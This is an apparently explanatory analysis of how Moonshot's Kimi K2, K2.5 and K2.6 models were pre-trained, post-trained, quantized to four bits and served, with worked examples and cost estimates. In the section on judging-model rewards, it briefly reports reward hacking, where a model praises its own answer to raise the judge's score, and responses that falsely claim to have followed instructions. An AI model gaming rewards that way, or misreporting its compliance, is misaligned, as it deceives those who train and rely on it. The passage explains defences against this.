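K2's text came from four areas: web text, code, mathematics and "knowledge". Moonshot says it checked each for correctness and quality and ran experiments to choose the data, mostly with methods from its earlier Kimi K1.5. It doesn't give the share of each area or name the sources.

According to the K2 report, Moonshot had a language model rewrite knowledge texts in different styles and from different perspectives. A model may not learn the facts in a text from one reading, but repeating the same text many times brings diminishing returns and can lead the model to memorise the wording. Long documents were rewritten in chunks, with the earlier chunks as context, and then joined. Moonshot checked that each version kept the meaning of the original.

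Moonshot tested the method by training an early K2 checkpoint on encyclopedia text in three ways. It measured the results on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Versions of the text | Passes through each version | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewrites | 1 | 28.94% |

Moonshot presents this as evidence for rephrasing, and the best method does beat plain repetition by 5.2 points. But 3.6 of those points come from replacing the original with a single rewrite, also repeated ten times, so variety in wording can't explain that part of the gain. Perhaps the facts were worded more directly in the rewrite, or in a form closer to the questions.

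Only the comparison between one rewrite and ten isolates the effect of variety, and the gain there was 1.6 points. With 4,326 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points either way, so this is weak evidence that variety helps. A larger experiment with several texts and training runs would test this better.

Moonshot also departed from the winning method when it prepared K2's actual training data, rephrasing each collection at most twice. It didn't explain why it stopped there. Cost may have been a factor, because a language model has to generate every rewritten token. Bai and colleagues also warn that it's still difficult to use synthetic text across many subjects without introducing factual errors or toxic content.

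For mathematics, Moonshot rewrote good documents in the style of study notes, following an earlier project called SwallowMath. It also translated mathematical material from other languages into English.

### From K2 to K2.5

K2.5 roughly doubled the number of tokens in the model's history. The table combines the stages from the K2 and *Kimi K2.5* reports.

| Stage | Data | Sequence length | Tokens | Parts trained |
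|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2, main run | Web text, code, mathematics, knowledge | 4,096 | 15.5T | Language model |
| K2, final phase | Not specified | 4,096, then 32K | 400B, then 60B | Language model |
| K2.5, vision encoder | Captions, alt text, object locations, text in images, video | 4,096 | 1T | Vision encoder |
| K2.5, joint pre-training | The above plus text, knowledge, documents mixing text and images, screenshots | 4,096 | 15T | Encoder and language model |
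| K2.5, mid-training | High-quality text and images, long documents and videos, reasoning | 32,768, rising to 262,144 | 500B, then 200B | Encoder and language model |
| K2.6 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

K2.5 may have skipped some or all of K2's final phase, depending on which checkpoint Moonshot started from.

The joint stage continued the model's text training while adding vision. Moonshot added text that wasn't in K2's training data, gave more weight to code, and limited how many times each source could be repeated. Without new text, training on another 15 trillion tokens would have involved a lot of repetition. The report doesn't give the proportion of code in the mixture, so readers can't tell how much this stage contributed to K2.6's programming ability.

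Mid-training is a shorter stage between the main pre-training and post-training. Developers use it to focus training on their best data once the model has learned the basics. K2.5's mid-training data included worked reasoning and long chains of thought, so the model had trained on such examples before fine-tuning began. Moonshot also extended the context window during this stage.

### Training on many chips

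Moonshot trained K2 on NVIDIA H800s, a version of the H100 chip made for the Chinese market. Each machine had eight H800s, 2 TB of RAM and eight 400-gigabit-per-second network links to other machines. Moonshot's setup worked with any multiple of 32 machines, but the company hasn't said how many it used.

Moonshot spread one copy of the model over 256 chips in 32 machines. It divided the layers into 16 groups, each on its own set of chips, and each set passed its results to the next (pipeline parallelism). It split the experts in each layer over 16 chips, so each chip held 24 of the layer's 384 experts.

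The weights took two bytes per parameter and the accumulated gradients four, for a total of about 6 TB, or 24 GB per chip. Other data that had to stay in memory brought this to about 30 GB of each chip's 80 GB. The rest went to activations, the intermediate results used to calculate gradients.

The activations still didn't fit in the chips' memory. Moonshot discarded those that took little work to recompute, stored some others in eight bits, and moved the rest to the machines' ordinary memory until they were needed. DeepSeek had used eight-bit calculations for V3, but Moonshot avoided them because early tests suggested that they could reduce quality.

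Halving the number of attention heads also affected this layout. Chips can send tokens to experts on other chips while they compute attention, which hides the delay. K2's attention takes less time than DeepSeek-V3's, so it can hide less delay. Moonshot therefore spread the experts over as few chips as it could.

K2.5 used almost the same infrastructure, with a full copy of the vision encoder added to every chip. In the earlier Kimi-VL, Moonshot kept the encoder on the chips that held the first group of layers and manually gave those chips fewer language-model layers to compensate. This frees some memory but can't adapt to batches that vary.

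Moonshot calls the new method the Decoupled Encoder Process. After encoding the images in a batch, the chips keep only the final outputs and discard the activations, which frees memory for the language model. Moonshot could therefore reuse the layout it had optimised for K2. To adjust the encoder at the end of the step, the chips encode the images again and recover the discarded activations.

Encoding everything twice sounds wasteful, but the encoder is small. Each image token comes from four patches, and each patch passes through about 0.4 billion parameters, so encoding takes roughly 5% as much arithmetic per image token as the language model does. (For video the figure is about 20%, because four frames share each token.)

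Moonshot reports 90% efficiency relative to text-only training but doesn't define the measure. It also gives no figure for the older arrangement, so the gain from the new one is unclear.

### What Moonshot hasn't disclosed

Nobody outside Moonshot can list the data K2.6 was trained on, because the company hasn't released the datasets for K2 or K2.5. It also hasn't said how much of the text was synthetic or which model did the rewriting. According to Neurohive, Moonshot described how it collected K3's data but didn't release those datasets either.

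Moonshot hasn't published the total computation or cost either. Bai and colleagues revised the K2 report in February 2026, about six months after first publishing it, and the revised version still has neither figure.

The cost of K2's main run can be roughly estimated from the 3 × 10²⁴ or so operations it took. An H800 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and large training runs often achieve 30% to 50% of that. That gives 1.7 to 2.8 million chip-hours, or $3.4 million to $5.6 million at $2 per hour. K2.5's language-model training would have cost about the same again. These figures leave out failed runs, experiments, data preparation, post-training and salaries, so the full cost of developing the models was certainly much higher.

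It is also unknown whether K2.6 had any further pre-training. Moonshot may have produced it from K2.5 with post-training alone, or it may have added another round of mid-training, perhaps with more code. The twelve-week gap between the releases doesn't rule out more mid-training, because by the same estimate 2,048 H800s could process another 15 trillion tokens in five to eight weeks. Moonshot could also have started before K2.5 came out.

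Moonshot's later publications don't show whether K2.6 had additional pre-training after K2.5. The *Kimi K3* report credits "refined training and data recipes" for part of K3's efficiency, but it compares K3 with K2 rather than K2.6. The weights of K2.5 and K2.6 are both public, so outsiders could measure how far they differ. Very small differences would be evidence against a long additional pre-training run. Large differences would be harder to interpret, because extensive reinforcement learning also changes the weights.

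## Post-training: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Moonshot AI has not published a recipe for K2.6's post-training. Neither the launch post nor the model card lists datasets, training stages or rewards.

Moonshot has described its post-training methods only for K2 and K2.5. It probably reused much of that pipeline for K2.6, but it hasn't confirmed this for any of the steps below.

### Fine-tuning on answers from other models

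Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the same objective as pre-training but uses examples that pair a request with a good answer. It trains the model to answer, reason and call tools in a consistent way.

According to the *Kimi K2.5* report, Moonshot used K2, K2 Thinking and private in-house expert models to write candidate answers for K2.5. It also used human annotation, prompt engineering and several stages of verification. Moonshot doesn't give the number of examples, the share from each model or the proportion that failed the checks. For K2, it had used K1.5 and in-house expert models in the same way, and people or language models filtered the results.

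K2.5 descends from the K2 base model, so K2 Thinking influenced it through these answers, not through its weights. K2 Thinking never had a full report, and the DeepLearning.AI article *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* lists its specific training methods and datasets as undisclosed.

### Synthetic practice with tools

Ordinary text has few examples of someone calling a tool, reading the result and changing their plan. Moonshot therefore built a pipeline to generate such examples for K2, and used the same approach to fine-tune K2.5.

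The pipeline starts with tool descriptions. Moonshot collected over 3,000 real tools from GitHub, all using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. It then had a language model invent more than 20,000 others. The model started from broad fields such as financial trading and robot control, divided each into specific applications, and wrote tools for each one.

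Next, the pipeline creates thousands of agents by combining different standing instructions with different sets of tools. Each agent gets tasks that range from simple to complex. Each task has a rubric that lists the success criteria, the expected pattern of tool use and points to check along the way.

The agent then attempts the task with a simulated user and simulated tools. Suppose the user asks a warehouse agent to send 40 boxes to another site. The agent checks the stock, the simulator returns 30, and the agent has to ask the user what to do. If it sends the 30 boxes, the simulator updates its records, so the next query returns zero. Moonshot also made the simulator produce occasional failures and odd cases. A language model then compares the whole attempt with the rubric, and the pipeline keeps only successful attempts.

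This produced tens of thousands of examples. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that simulated tools can behave differently from real ones. For programming, Moonshot therefore ran real code in sandboxes (isolated environments) and checked the results with real test suites. Moonshot says the data significantly improved K2's tool use but gives no scores with and without it.

Outsiders can't repeat this work because Moonshot hasn't released the data. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a paper on training small agents, finds the same problem with Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and other models, whose developers rely heavily on synthetic tasks but don't describe in detail how they made them.

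### Zero-vision fine-tuning

K2.5 also had to learn to use tools on images. A pre-trained model that can describe a photo doesn't automatically enlarge one corner of it or measure an object. Reinforcement learning (RL) can't easily teach this from scratch, because it strengthens behavior the model already shows some of the time. Developers usually address this by fine-tuning on worked visual examples. Good examples are scarce, and many existing ones involve only simple diagrams and a few operations such as cropping, rotating and flipping.

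Moonshot fine-tuned K2.5 on text alone, a method it calls zero-vision SFT. The model performs any operation on an image by writing code in IPython, an interactive version of Python. For example, it can count dark dots on a white card with a program that converts the image to black and white, groups neighbouring black pixels and prints the number of groups. A model can learn to write such a program from text, as it learns to write any other.

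Moonshot reports that K2.5 could then apply this to real images, estimating the sizes of objects, locating and counting them, and reading text. Moonshot attributes this to joint pre-training, which had already connected images and text closely enough for a skill learned in one to work in the other. Code also gives the model far more options than a short list of operations such as cropping and flipping.

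In preliminary experiments, fine-tuning on both text and images gave much worse results on visual tasks that required tools than fine-tuning on text alone. Moonshot suggests the cause was a lack of good visual data. With a small, narrow set of examples, the model may have learned to copy a few routines and stopped trying others. Moonshot gives no scores for this comparison and doesn't say how many visual examples it used, so the result doesn't show that images generally harm fine-tuning. Moonshot later fine-tuned K2.5 on images too, using successful attempts it collected after RL had improved the model's work with them.

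After zero-vision SFT, K2.5 sometimes ignored images it needed. Moonshot addressed this with RL on three kinds of task: locating and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and solving science and mathematics problems chosen because they require the image. K2.5's scores on four vision benchmarks kept rising as this training continued.

Moonshot then trained on text and images together. It grouped the RL tasks by ability, such as knowledge, reasoning, coding or acting as an agent, and included both kinds of input in each group.

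### The reinforcement learning objective

For each problem, K2.5 generates K responses and each one gets a reward *r*. The training software then adjusts the weights to increase

(1/N) × sum over all tokens of [ clip(ρ, α, β) × (r − r̄) − τ (log ρ)² ]

ρ = new probability of the token / old probability of the token

averaged over many problems. N is the total number of tokens in the responses.

The term r̄ is the average reward of the K responses, so r − r̄ measures how far a response's reward is above or below that average. If one of four responses is correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. The correct response gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Every token in a response gets the same value because the reward applies to the whole response.

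If all four responses are correct, or all four are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For K2, Moonshot therefore measured how often the fine-tuned model solved each mathematics, science or logic problem and kept only the moderately difficult ones.

The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the response. It starts at about one. Training raises it for tokens in better responses and lowers it for tokens in worse ones.

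The last term discourages large changes. It is zero when ρ is one and grows as the probability rises or falls, with τ setting its strength. Doubling or halving a token's probability gives the same penalty, about 0.48τ.

### Masking tokens that have drifted

The clip function keeps a few tokens from having too much influence. It leaves ρ unchanged between α and β, and outside that range it replaces ρ with the nearest limit. There, a small change in the weights no longer changes the clipped value, so the reward stops affecting that token. Moonshot calls this gradient masking.

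Moonshot hasn't published the limits, but suppose they are 0.5 and 2. If the probability of a token in a correct response has risen from 0.30 to 0.45, its ratio is 1.5 and the reward can still raise its probability. A token that has risen from 0.10 to 0.25 has a ratio of 2.5, which is above the upper limit, so the reward no longer affects it. In the formula as printed, the τ term still applies and pulls that token's probability back towards 0.10.

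Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method, also clips, but it accounts for the direction of the change. If the probability of a token in a correct response has fallen from 0.40 to 0.10, PPO still pushes it back up. K2.5's rule masks the token because its probability has changed too much, regardless of direction.

That discards some useful corrections, but a large ratio can be a sign of unreliable data. Moonshot generates responses with one program, built for speed, and calculates the weight changes with another. Even with identical weights, the two programs can give slightly different probabilities because they round numbers differently, and a tiny difference may send a token to a different expert. Moonshot can also pause a long agent task and resume it in a later round, so part of a response may come from older weights.

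K2's objective was more exposed to such errors. For each response, the software minimised

(r − r̄ − τ log P)²

where P is the ratio of new to old probability for the whole response. The squared term is smallest when log P equals (r − r̄)/τ, so each response has a specific target for how much more or less likely it should become. But P is the product of all the token ratios. If the two programs disagreed by 0.1% on every token in the same direction, P would be off by a factor of about 70 billion after 25,000 tokens. Real errors partly cancel out, but long responses still leave a lot of room for them to build up.

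Moonshot reports that masking was essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls. It doesn't show a run without it.

The explanation in the *Kimi K2.5* report doesn't quite match its formula. The text refers to log-ratios and to minimising the objective, but the printed formula clips the plain ratio and only makes sense if maximised. Neither discrepancy matters much, because limits of 0.5 and 2 on the ratio equal limits of −0.69 and 0.69 on its logarithm, and reversing the sign turns maximising into minimising.

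Moonshot used two other techniques in K2's RL, but doesn't say whether it kept them for K2.5. It mixed in training on hand-picked examples so that K2 wouldn't lose skills the RL tasks didn't cover. It also gradually lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, so that K2 tried more varied approaches early in training and gave more consistent answers later.

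This training requires many attempts, so K2.5's RL software can manage up to 100,000 agent tasks at once, each with its own environment and tools. Moonshot used the same algorithm to train K2.5 to direct agent swarms.

### Rewards a program can calculate

For tasks with a definite answer, fixed rules determine the reward, based on whether a mathematics solution has the right answer or a program passes its tests. For K2, Moonshot built programming tasks from issues and proposed code changes on GitHub, with tests to check whether a fix worked. The company's system could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at a time.

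Some instructions, such as a length limit, are easy to check, while others need a language model's judgement. Moonshot added a separate check for K2 responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

K2.5's visual tasks needed more varied rewards:

| Task | What determines the reward |
|---|---|
| Drawing boxes around objects | F1 score, with partial credit for overlapping boxes |
| Pointing at objects | F1 score, with partial credit that falls with distance |
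| Tracing an object's outline | Overlap between the traced area and the correct one |
| Reading text in an image | Number of character edits needed to correct the answer, relative to length |
| Counting | Difference between the answer and the correct count |
| Synthetic visual puzzles | Judgement by K2 |

Overlap here is the area two shapes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels on each side and the model draws one of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67.

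The F1 score also accounts for missing and extra boxes. If an image has two objects and the model draws three boxes, two of them with overlaps of 0.8 and 0.6 and one in the wrong place, the usual formula gives

2 × (0.8 + 0.6) / (2 + 3) = 0.56

Partial credit helps because the objective compares responses with each other. If only a perfect box earned a reward, four near misses would all score zero and the model would learn nothing from them. With graded rewards, it can learn from the closest attempt.

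### Rewards from a judging model

Moonshot had K2 compare pairs of its own responses, using written rubrics, to assess qualities a program can't measure, such as whether an essay reads well or a web page looks good. Moonshot first trained K2 as a judge using examples of preferred and rejected answers. During RL, it kept updating the judge with responses to problems that had checkable answers, hoping this would make its other judgements more reliable.

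The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* includes some of these rubrics. The core ones favour responses that are clear and relevant, keep a conversation going naturally, and stick to the subject without flattery. Two stricter rules forbid opening with a compliment or explaining why the response is good. Moonshot added these rules to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Without them, a model might get a higher score from the judge by praising its own response.

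The rubrics may also have made K2's answers sound overconfident. Moonshot warns that the rubrics penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single, decisive answer even when a question is open. Moonshot hasn't said whether it corrected this in K2.5 or K2.6.

For K2.5, Moonshot used generative reward models (GRMs), language models that evaluate responses in more detail, and applied them to many more kinds of work. It used them to evaluate coding agents, search agents and agents that produce things such as documents, as well as ordinary chat. The criteria included helpfulness, relevance, appropriate detail, strict adherence to instructions and the aesthetic quality of what the agent made. Moonshot used GRMs in addition to the checkable rewards, so a coding agent's reward could depend on more than whether its program passed the tests.

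Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different kinds of tasks, which makes it harder for a model to exploit one judge's preferences. However, it hasn't published K2.5's rubrics or measurements of how often the generative reward models agree with people. These omissions matter most for aesthetic quality, which has no correct answer to check against.

### Did visual training improve text scores?

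Moonshot tested K2.5 on text before and after the visual RL stage and found that all three scores had risen:

| Test | Before visual RL | After visual RL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 84.7 | 86.4 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3 | 86.4 | +2.1 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 56.7 | 58.9 | +2.2 |

The MMLU-Pro gain is the least likely to be due to chance. The test has about 12,000 questions, so 1.7 points is around 200 more correct answers. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, and its gain is about four more correct answers. Moonshot normally averages eight runs on that test because the results vary a lot, but doesn't say how many it used here. On LongBench v2, the gain is about 11 questions out of 500.

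Even if all three gains are real, the images may not have caused them. Moonshot didn't report a control in which the same model got the same amount of RL on text alone. Many of the visual tasks were science and mathematics problems, and practice at solving such problems, with or without diagrams, could help with GPQA-Diamond. More RL of almost any kind might have raised the scores as much or more.

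K2.5's final scores fit that explanation. The joint RL that followed used a different mixture of tasks, and the same three scores rose again, to 87.1 on MMLU-Pro, 87.6 on GPQA-Diamond and 61.0 on LongBench v2. This isn't a proper control either, since the later training also included images.

Moonshot's explanation is that visual RL made K2.5 better at extracting structured information and less uncertain on text questions that resemble counting or reading from an image. Moonshot mentions an analysis but doesn't show it. One way to test the explanation would be to train two copies of the model on the same problems, one with the diagrams and one with written descriptions of them. If the copy trained with diagrams improved more on text, the extra improvement could be attributed to the images.

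The results do support the more modest claim that visual RL didn't damage K2.5's text abilities on these tests. That was a risk because training on one kind of task can weaken performance on others.

### Toggle: alternating short and long answers

RL tends to make responses longer, since extra reasoning often helps the model reach the right answer. Users then pay for more tokens and wait longer. For K2, Moonshot set a token limit for each type of task, then cut off and penalized responses that exceeded it. This made responses shorter, but Moonshot found that models trained under strict limits couldn't make good use of extra tokens on hard problems, because they had learned to stop early.

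Toggle alternates between two phases, each lasting a fixed number of training rounds. In the capped phase, a correct response earns its reward only if it stays within a token budget for that problem. In the uncapped phase, a correct response can run up to the general maximum and still earn its reward. The cap doesn't apply to problems the model usually gets wrong, so the model isn't pushed to save tokens before it can solve them.

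Moonshot sets each budget once, at the start of training, from the lengths of correct responses to the problem. It uses a percentile that it doesn't disclose. Suppose that it is the 50th, that the cap applies when the model solves a problem more than 60% of the time, and that the model makes these five attempts:

| Attempt | Result | Tokens | Reward, capped | r − r̄, capped | Reward, uncapped | r − r̄, uncapped |
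|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 8,000 | 1 | +0.6 | 1 | +0.2 |
| B | Correct | 10,000 | 1 | +0.6 | 1 | +0.2 |
| C | Correct | 12,000 | 0 | −0.4 | 1 | +0.2 |
| D | Correct | 20,000 | 0 | −0.4 | 1 | +0.2 |
| E | Wrong | 15,000 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.8 |

Four of the five attempts are correct, so the cap applies. The budget is 11,000 tokens, the median length of the correct attempts. In the capped phase, attempts C and D count as failures, and the model learns to favour approaches like A and B. In the uncapped phase, all four correct attempts count equally and only E counts as a failure. If D had been the only correct attempt, the success rate would have been 20% and D would have kept its reward in both phases.

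Moonshot tested Toggle on K2 Thinking and reports that it cut output length by 25% to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. Much of the reduction came from dropping repeated checks and mechanical calculations. Training with Toggle only on mathematics and programming also shortened responses on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, with slightly lower scores.

These results show that Toggle saves tokens. It is less clear whether Toggle also solves the problem with strict limits, because Moonshot doesn't compare a model trained with Toggle to one trained under a constant cap and then allowed to write more.

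K2.5 averaged about 24,000 tokens per problem across seven reasoning tests, compared with 28,700 for K2 Thinking, and scored higher on all seven. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the whole reduction to Toggle. K2.5 still used many more tokens than Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged 14,000 on the same tests. Moonshot's K2.6 documents list maximum response lengths but no averages.

### Clues about K2.6

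K2.6's benchmark scores offer some indirect evidence about what Moonshot changed. By Moonshot's figures, K2.6's largest gains over K2.5 include tests of tool use, such as Toolathlon (27.8 to 50.0) and MCPMark (29.5 to 55.9). Its score on GPQA-Diamond, where the model only answers questions, rose from 87.6 to 90.5.

The vision tests show the same pattern more clearly, because Moonshot AI lists results for four of them with and without Python:

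| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with Python | K2.6 alone | K2.6 with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 36.5 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 |
| CharXiv | 77.5 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 86.7 |
| MathVision | 84.2 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | 78.5 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 80.1 |

K2.6 was much better than K2.5 at using code to examine images, but only slightly better at answering directly from them. Using Python raised K2.5's score on BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, by four points and K2.6's by nearly 29. On CharXiv and MathVision, the gain from Python rose from about one point for K2.5 to about six for K2.6.

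The most likely explanation is that Moonshot gave K2.6 more training on tasks with tools, including visual tasks. The scores aren't enough to determine whether that training was RL, fine-tuning on successful attempts or both. The test set-up may also account for part of the difference, since Moonshot allowed up to 50 steps in the Python tests and doesn't say whether K2.5 had the same limit.

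## Four-bit weights and what it takes to run the model

Moonshot AI stores most of K2.6's weights in four bits each instead of the usual 16. This cuts the download from about 2 TB to 595 GB, small enough to fit on one server with eight large chips. Moonshot reused the method from K2 Thinking, so the details below come from that model and from outside developers who copied the method or ran the models.

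### Rounding to 16 levels

Four bits can represent 16 different values. To fit weights into them, which developers call quantization, software divides the weights into small groups and calculates a scale for each group:

scale = largest absolute weight in the group / 7

stored number = round(weight / scale)

restored weight = stored number × scale

The stored numbers run from −7 to 7, so one of the 16 values goes unused. In this group of five weights, the scale is 0.070 / 7 = 0.010:

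| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.021 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| −0.070 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.070 | 0 |
| 0.034 | 3.4 | 3 | 0.030 | 0.004 |
| 0.006 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| −0.048 | −4.8 | −5 | −0.050 | 0.002 |

Each error is at most half the scale, or 0.005 here. But one unusually large weight makes its whole group less accurate, so keeping groups small limits the damage. If the group also contained a weight of 0.70, the scale would rise to 0.10 and four of the five weights above would become zero.

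Only the routed experts in K2.6 use the four-bit format INT4. Their weights are quantized in groups of 32, according to casperhansen's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-INT4-RTN*, a version of another model quantized with Kimi's settings. The attention matrices and the shared experts stay at 16 bits. They hold few of the parameters, so shrinking them would save little memory.

### Training with the rounding switched on

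Moonshot used quantization-aware training (QAT), in which the model trains under the same rounding it will have when people use it. Rounding the weights after training would be simplest, but every weight would shift slightly and the model would have no chance to adjust. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* states that the company applied QAT during post-training, and only to the mixture-of-experts components.

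Moonshot's post doesn't describe the procedure. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) describes an open reproduction by SGLang developers. The training program keeps a 16-bit master copy of the weights. At each step it rounds the weights to INT4 levels, immediately converts them back, and calculates the loss with the resulting values. It then applies the update to the master copy.

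Rounding makes training harder because it hides small changes to the weights. Raising the third weight in the table from 0.034 to 0.0341 still gives a restored value of 0.030, so the loss doesn't change and the true gradient is zero. The program therefore calculates the gradient as if there were no rounding, a trick called the straight-through estimator. Small updates build up in the master copy until the weight passes 0.035 and the restored value jumps to 0.040. Other weights can also shift to compensate for the remaining rounding errors.

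Moonshot adopted QAT because quantization often hurts reasoning models badly. These models write very long outputs, and each token depends on the ones before it. If rounding caused one serious mistake per 100,000 tokens and the model didn't correct them, mistakes would affect about 0.5% of 500-token answers but about 30% of 36,000-token answers.

Moonshot reports all of K2 Thinking's benchmark results at INT4 but doesn't compare them with results at 16 bits or without QAT. LMSYS tested QAT during reinforcement learning by measuring the difference between the token probabilities computed by the training program and those computed by the program generating the responses. When responses were generated at INT4 without QAT, this difference grew during training. With QAT, it stayed close to the level seen in ordinary 16-bit training, and scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose about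 as much as they did at 16 bits.

QAT followed by 16-bit generation also did poorly, because the weights had adapted to rounding that was no longer there. So Moonshot probably isn't keeping a better, higher-precision version of K2.6 for itself. The experiments don't show how much accuracy K2 Thinking or K2.6 would have lost from rounding at the end of training.

### Adding up the download

The expert dimensions on the model card are enough to predict the size of the download, assuming that each scale takes 16 bits:

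| Part | Numbers stored (billions) | Bits each | Size (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 1,014.7 | 4 | 507.3 |
| Scales, one per 32 weights | 31.7 | 16 | 63.4 |
| Everything else, including the vision encoder | 12.2 | 16 | 24.3 |
| Total | | | 595 |

Unsloth, which makes software for running and fine-tuning models, lists its lossless conversion of K2.6 at 595 GB. The model would take up 2,054 GB if all its weights were stored at 16 bits.

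An extra layer might account for the 14 billion parameters missing from the earlier count of K2, but Moonshot seems to have left any such layer out of the released weights. The layer would add about 10 GB to the download. Without it, K2 Thinking, which has no vision encoder, should come to 594 GB, and *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* gives that figure for the actual download.

### Is it twice as fast?

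Moonshot says INT4 roughly doubled K2 Thinking's generation speed. The model card, as reproduced in NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* (2025), limits the claim to "low-latency mode", a setup that gives a few users fast responses. Neither Moonshot's statement nor the model card specifies the baseline for the comparison.

One would expect speed to roughly double compared with 16-bit weights. At 16 bits, the chips have to read around 63 GB of weights per token for a single user. INT4 reduces the routed experts' share from 42 GB to 12 GB and leaves the other 21 GB unchanged, for a total of 33 GB. The arithmetic doesn't get faster, because the chips convert the weights back to 16-bit numbers before multiplying.

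Compared with eight-bit weights, the gain for one user should almost vanish. An entirely eight-bit model would read about 32 GB per token, since its attention weights would shrink too. This matters because the original K2 Instruct was a 1 TB download, or about eight bits per weight. LMSYS indeed found INT4 only slightly faster than eight-bit weights on the same number of servers. The large gain came from fitting K2 Thinking on one server instead of two, which removed the slow traffic between them. (Despite the title, one H200 chip can't hold the model. The weights alone would fill more than four.)

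### Machines that can hold K2.6

Dell's copy of the model card lists four compatible servers, two with NVIDIA chips (H200 or B300) and two with AMD chips (MI300X or MI355X). A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of chip memory, as Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* notes. After loading an equal share of the weights, each chip has about 66 GB left. If every chip holds the whole key-value cache, that is enough for three full 256K-token conversations, not counting the software's working memory.

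vLLM's recipe for K2.6 gives about 640 GB as an alternative to the H200 server, and Hyperstack, which rents out chips, calls eight 80 GB H100s the minimum practical configuration. That leaves less than 6 GB per chip. At 70 KB per token, the cache would run out at around 80,000 tokens, so a full window would need a smaller number format for the cache or software that divides the text among the chips. A server can therefore meet the minimum and still fall well short of the advertised context length.

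Compressing the model further saves memory but lowers quality. Unsloth's smallest listed version stores many weights in two bits and takes 340 GB, but its perplexity rises from 1.84 to 2.41, which means the typical probability the model gives the correct next token falls from about 54% to 41%. This loss is large enough that the lossless version is the better choice for anyone who has the memory.

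### Measured speeds

Moonshot recommends three inference engines, which are programs that load the weights and generate tokens. vLLM and SGLang are mainly for servers whose chips can hold the whole model. KTransformers keeps most of the experts in ordinary memory, where the computer's main processors run them. The example command in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.6 Deployment Guide* puts only 30 of each layer's 384 experts on the graphics chips. The guide reports 24.5 tokens per second while serving 48 requests at once on eight L20s (a cheaper NVIDIA chip) and two Intel processors. If that is the total for all 48 requests, each user gets about one token every two seconds.

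SGLang's developers published speed tests on two servers. They tested the NVIDIA server with K2.5, which should be as fast as K2.6 because it has the same architecture. Jeff Geerling ran K2 Thinking on linked Mac Studios, Apple desktop computers with up to 512 GB of memory, and AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* reported his speeds.

| Hardware | Model | Requests at once | Tokens per second, all requests together |
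|---|---|---|---|
| 8 NVIDIA H200s | K2.5 | 1 | 106 |
| 8 NVIDIA H200s | K2.5 | 16 | 258 |
| 8 NVIDIA H200s | K2.5 | 100 | 254 |
| 4 AMD MI350Xs | K2.6 | 1 | 27 |
| 4 AMD MI350Xs | K2.6 | 16 | 77 |
| 2 Mac Studios | K2 Thinking | 1 | 21.6 |
| 4 Mac Studios | K2 Thinking | 1 | 28.3 |

The server tests used short prompts and answers. When answers averaged about 4,400 tokens, the H200 server slowed to 65 tokens per second for a single user. At that speed, 36,000 tokens of reasoning would take about nine minutes.

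Surprisingly, 100 requests gave no more output than 16. The server briefly reached almost 1,200 tokens per second, and the test didn't use the attention setting that SGLang recommends for heavy traffic. A well-tuned service should therefore do considerably better.

The Macs are the cheapest of these machines. Each costs $10,000 (Geerling, *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*), and the 595 GB of weights need at least two. In *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, Weinbach (2025) got 25 tokens per second from K2 with Apple's fast new way of linking the machines, and 5 over a standard connection.

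Willison (2026) noted in March that one developer had reported running K2.5 on an even smaller machine, a MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory, by reading the experts for each token from disk. Willison gives no speed. A drive that reads 6 GB per second would take two seconds to load the 12 GB of expert weights used for each token, though keeping frequently used experts in memory would reduce that time.

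Renting is expensive for one person. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* lists $1.86 to $2.60 per chip-hour for a newer NVIDIA chip. At those rates, eight chips would cost $15 to $21 an hour, or at least $130,000 a year. One user generating 106 tokens per second without a break would pay roughly $39 to $54 per million tokens. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K2.6 on GPU Cloud* (2026) estimates about $2.17 per million tokens on eight H200s, presumably assuming many simultaneous users. Spheron sells this service, so its estimate may be optimistic, but sharing a server clearly cuts the cost a lot. Most people who want K2.6 will therefore use a copy that a company hosts.

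### The same weights on different hosts

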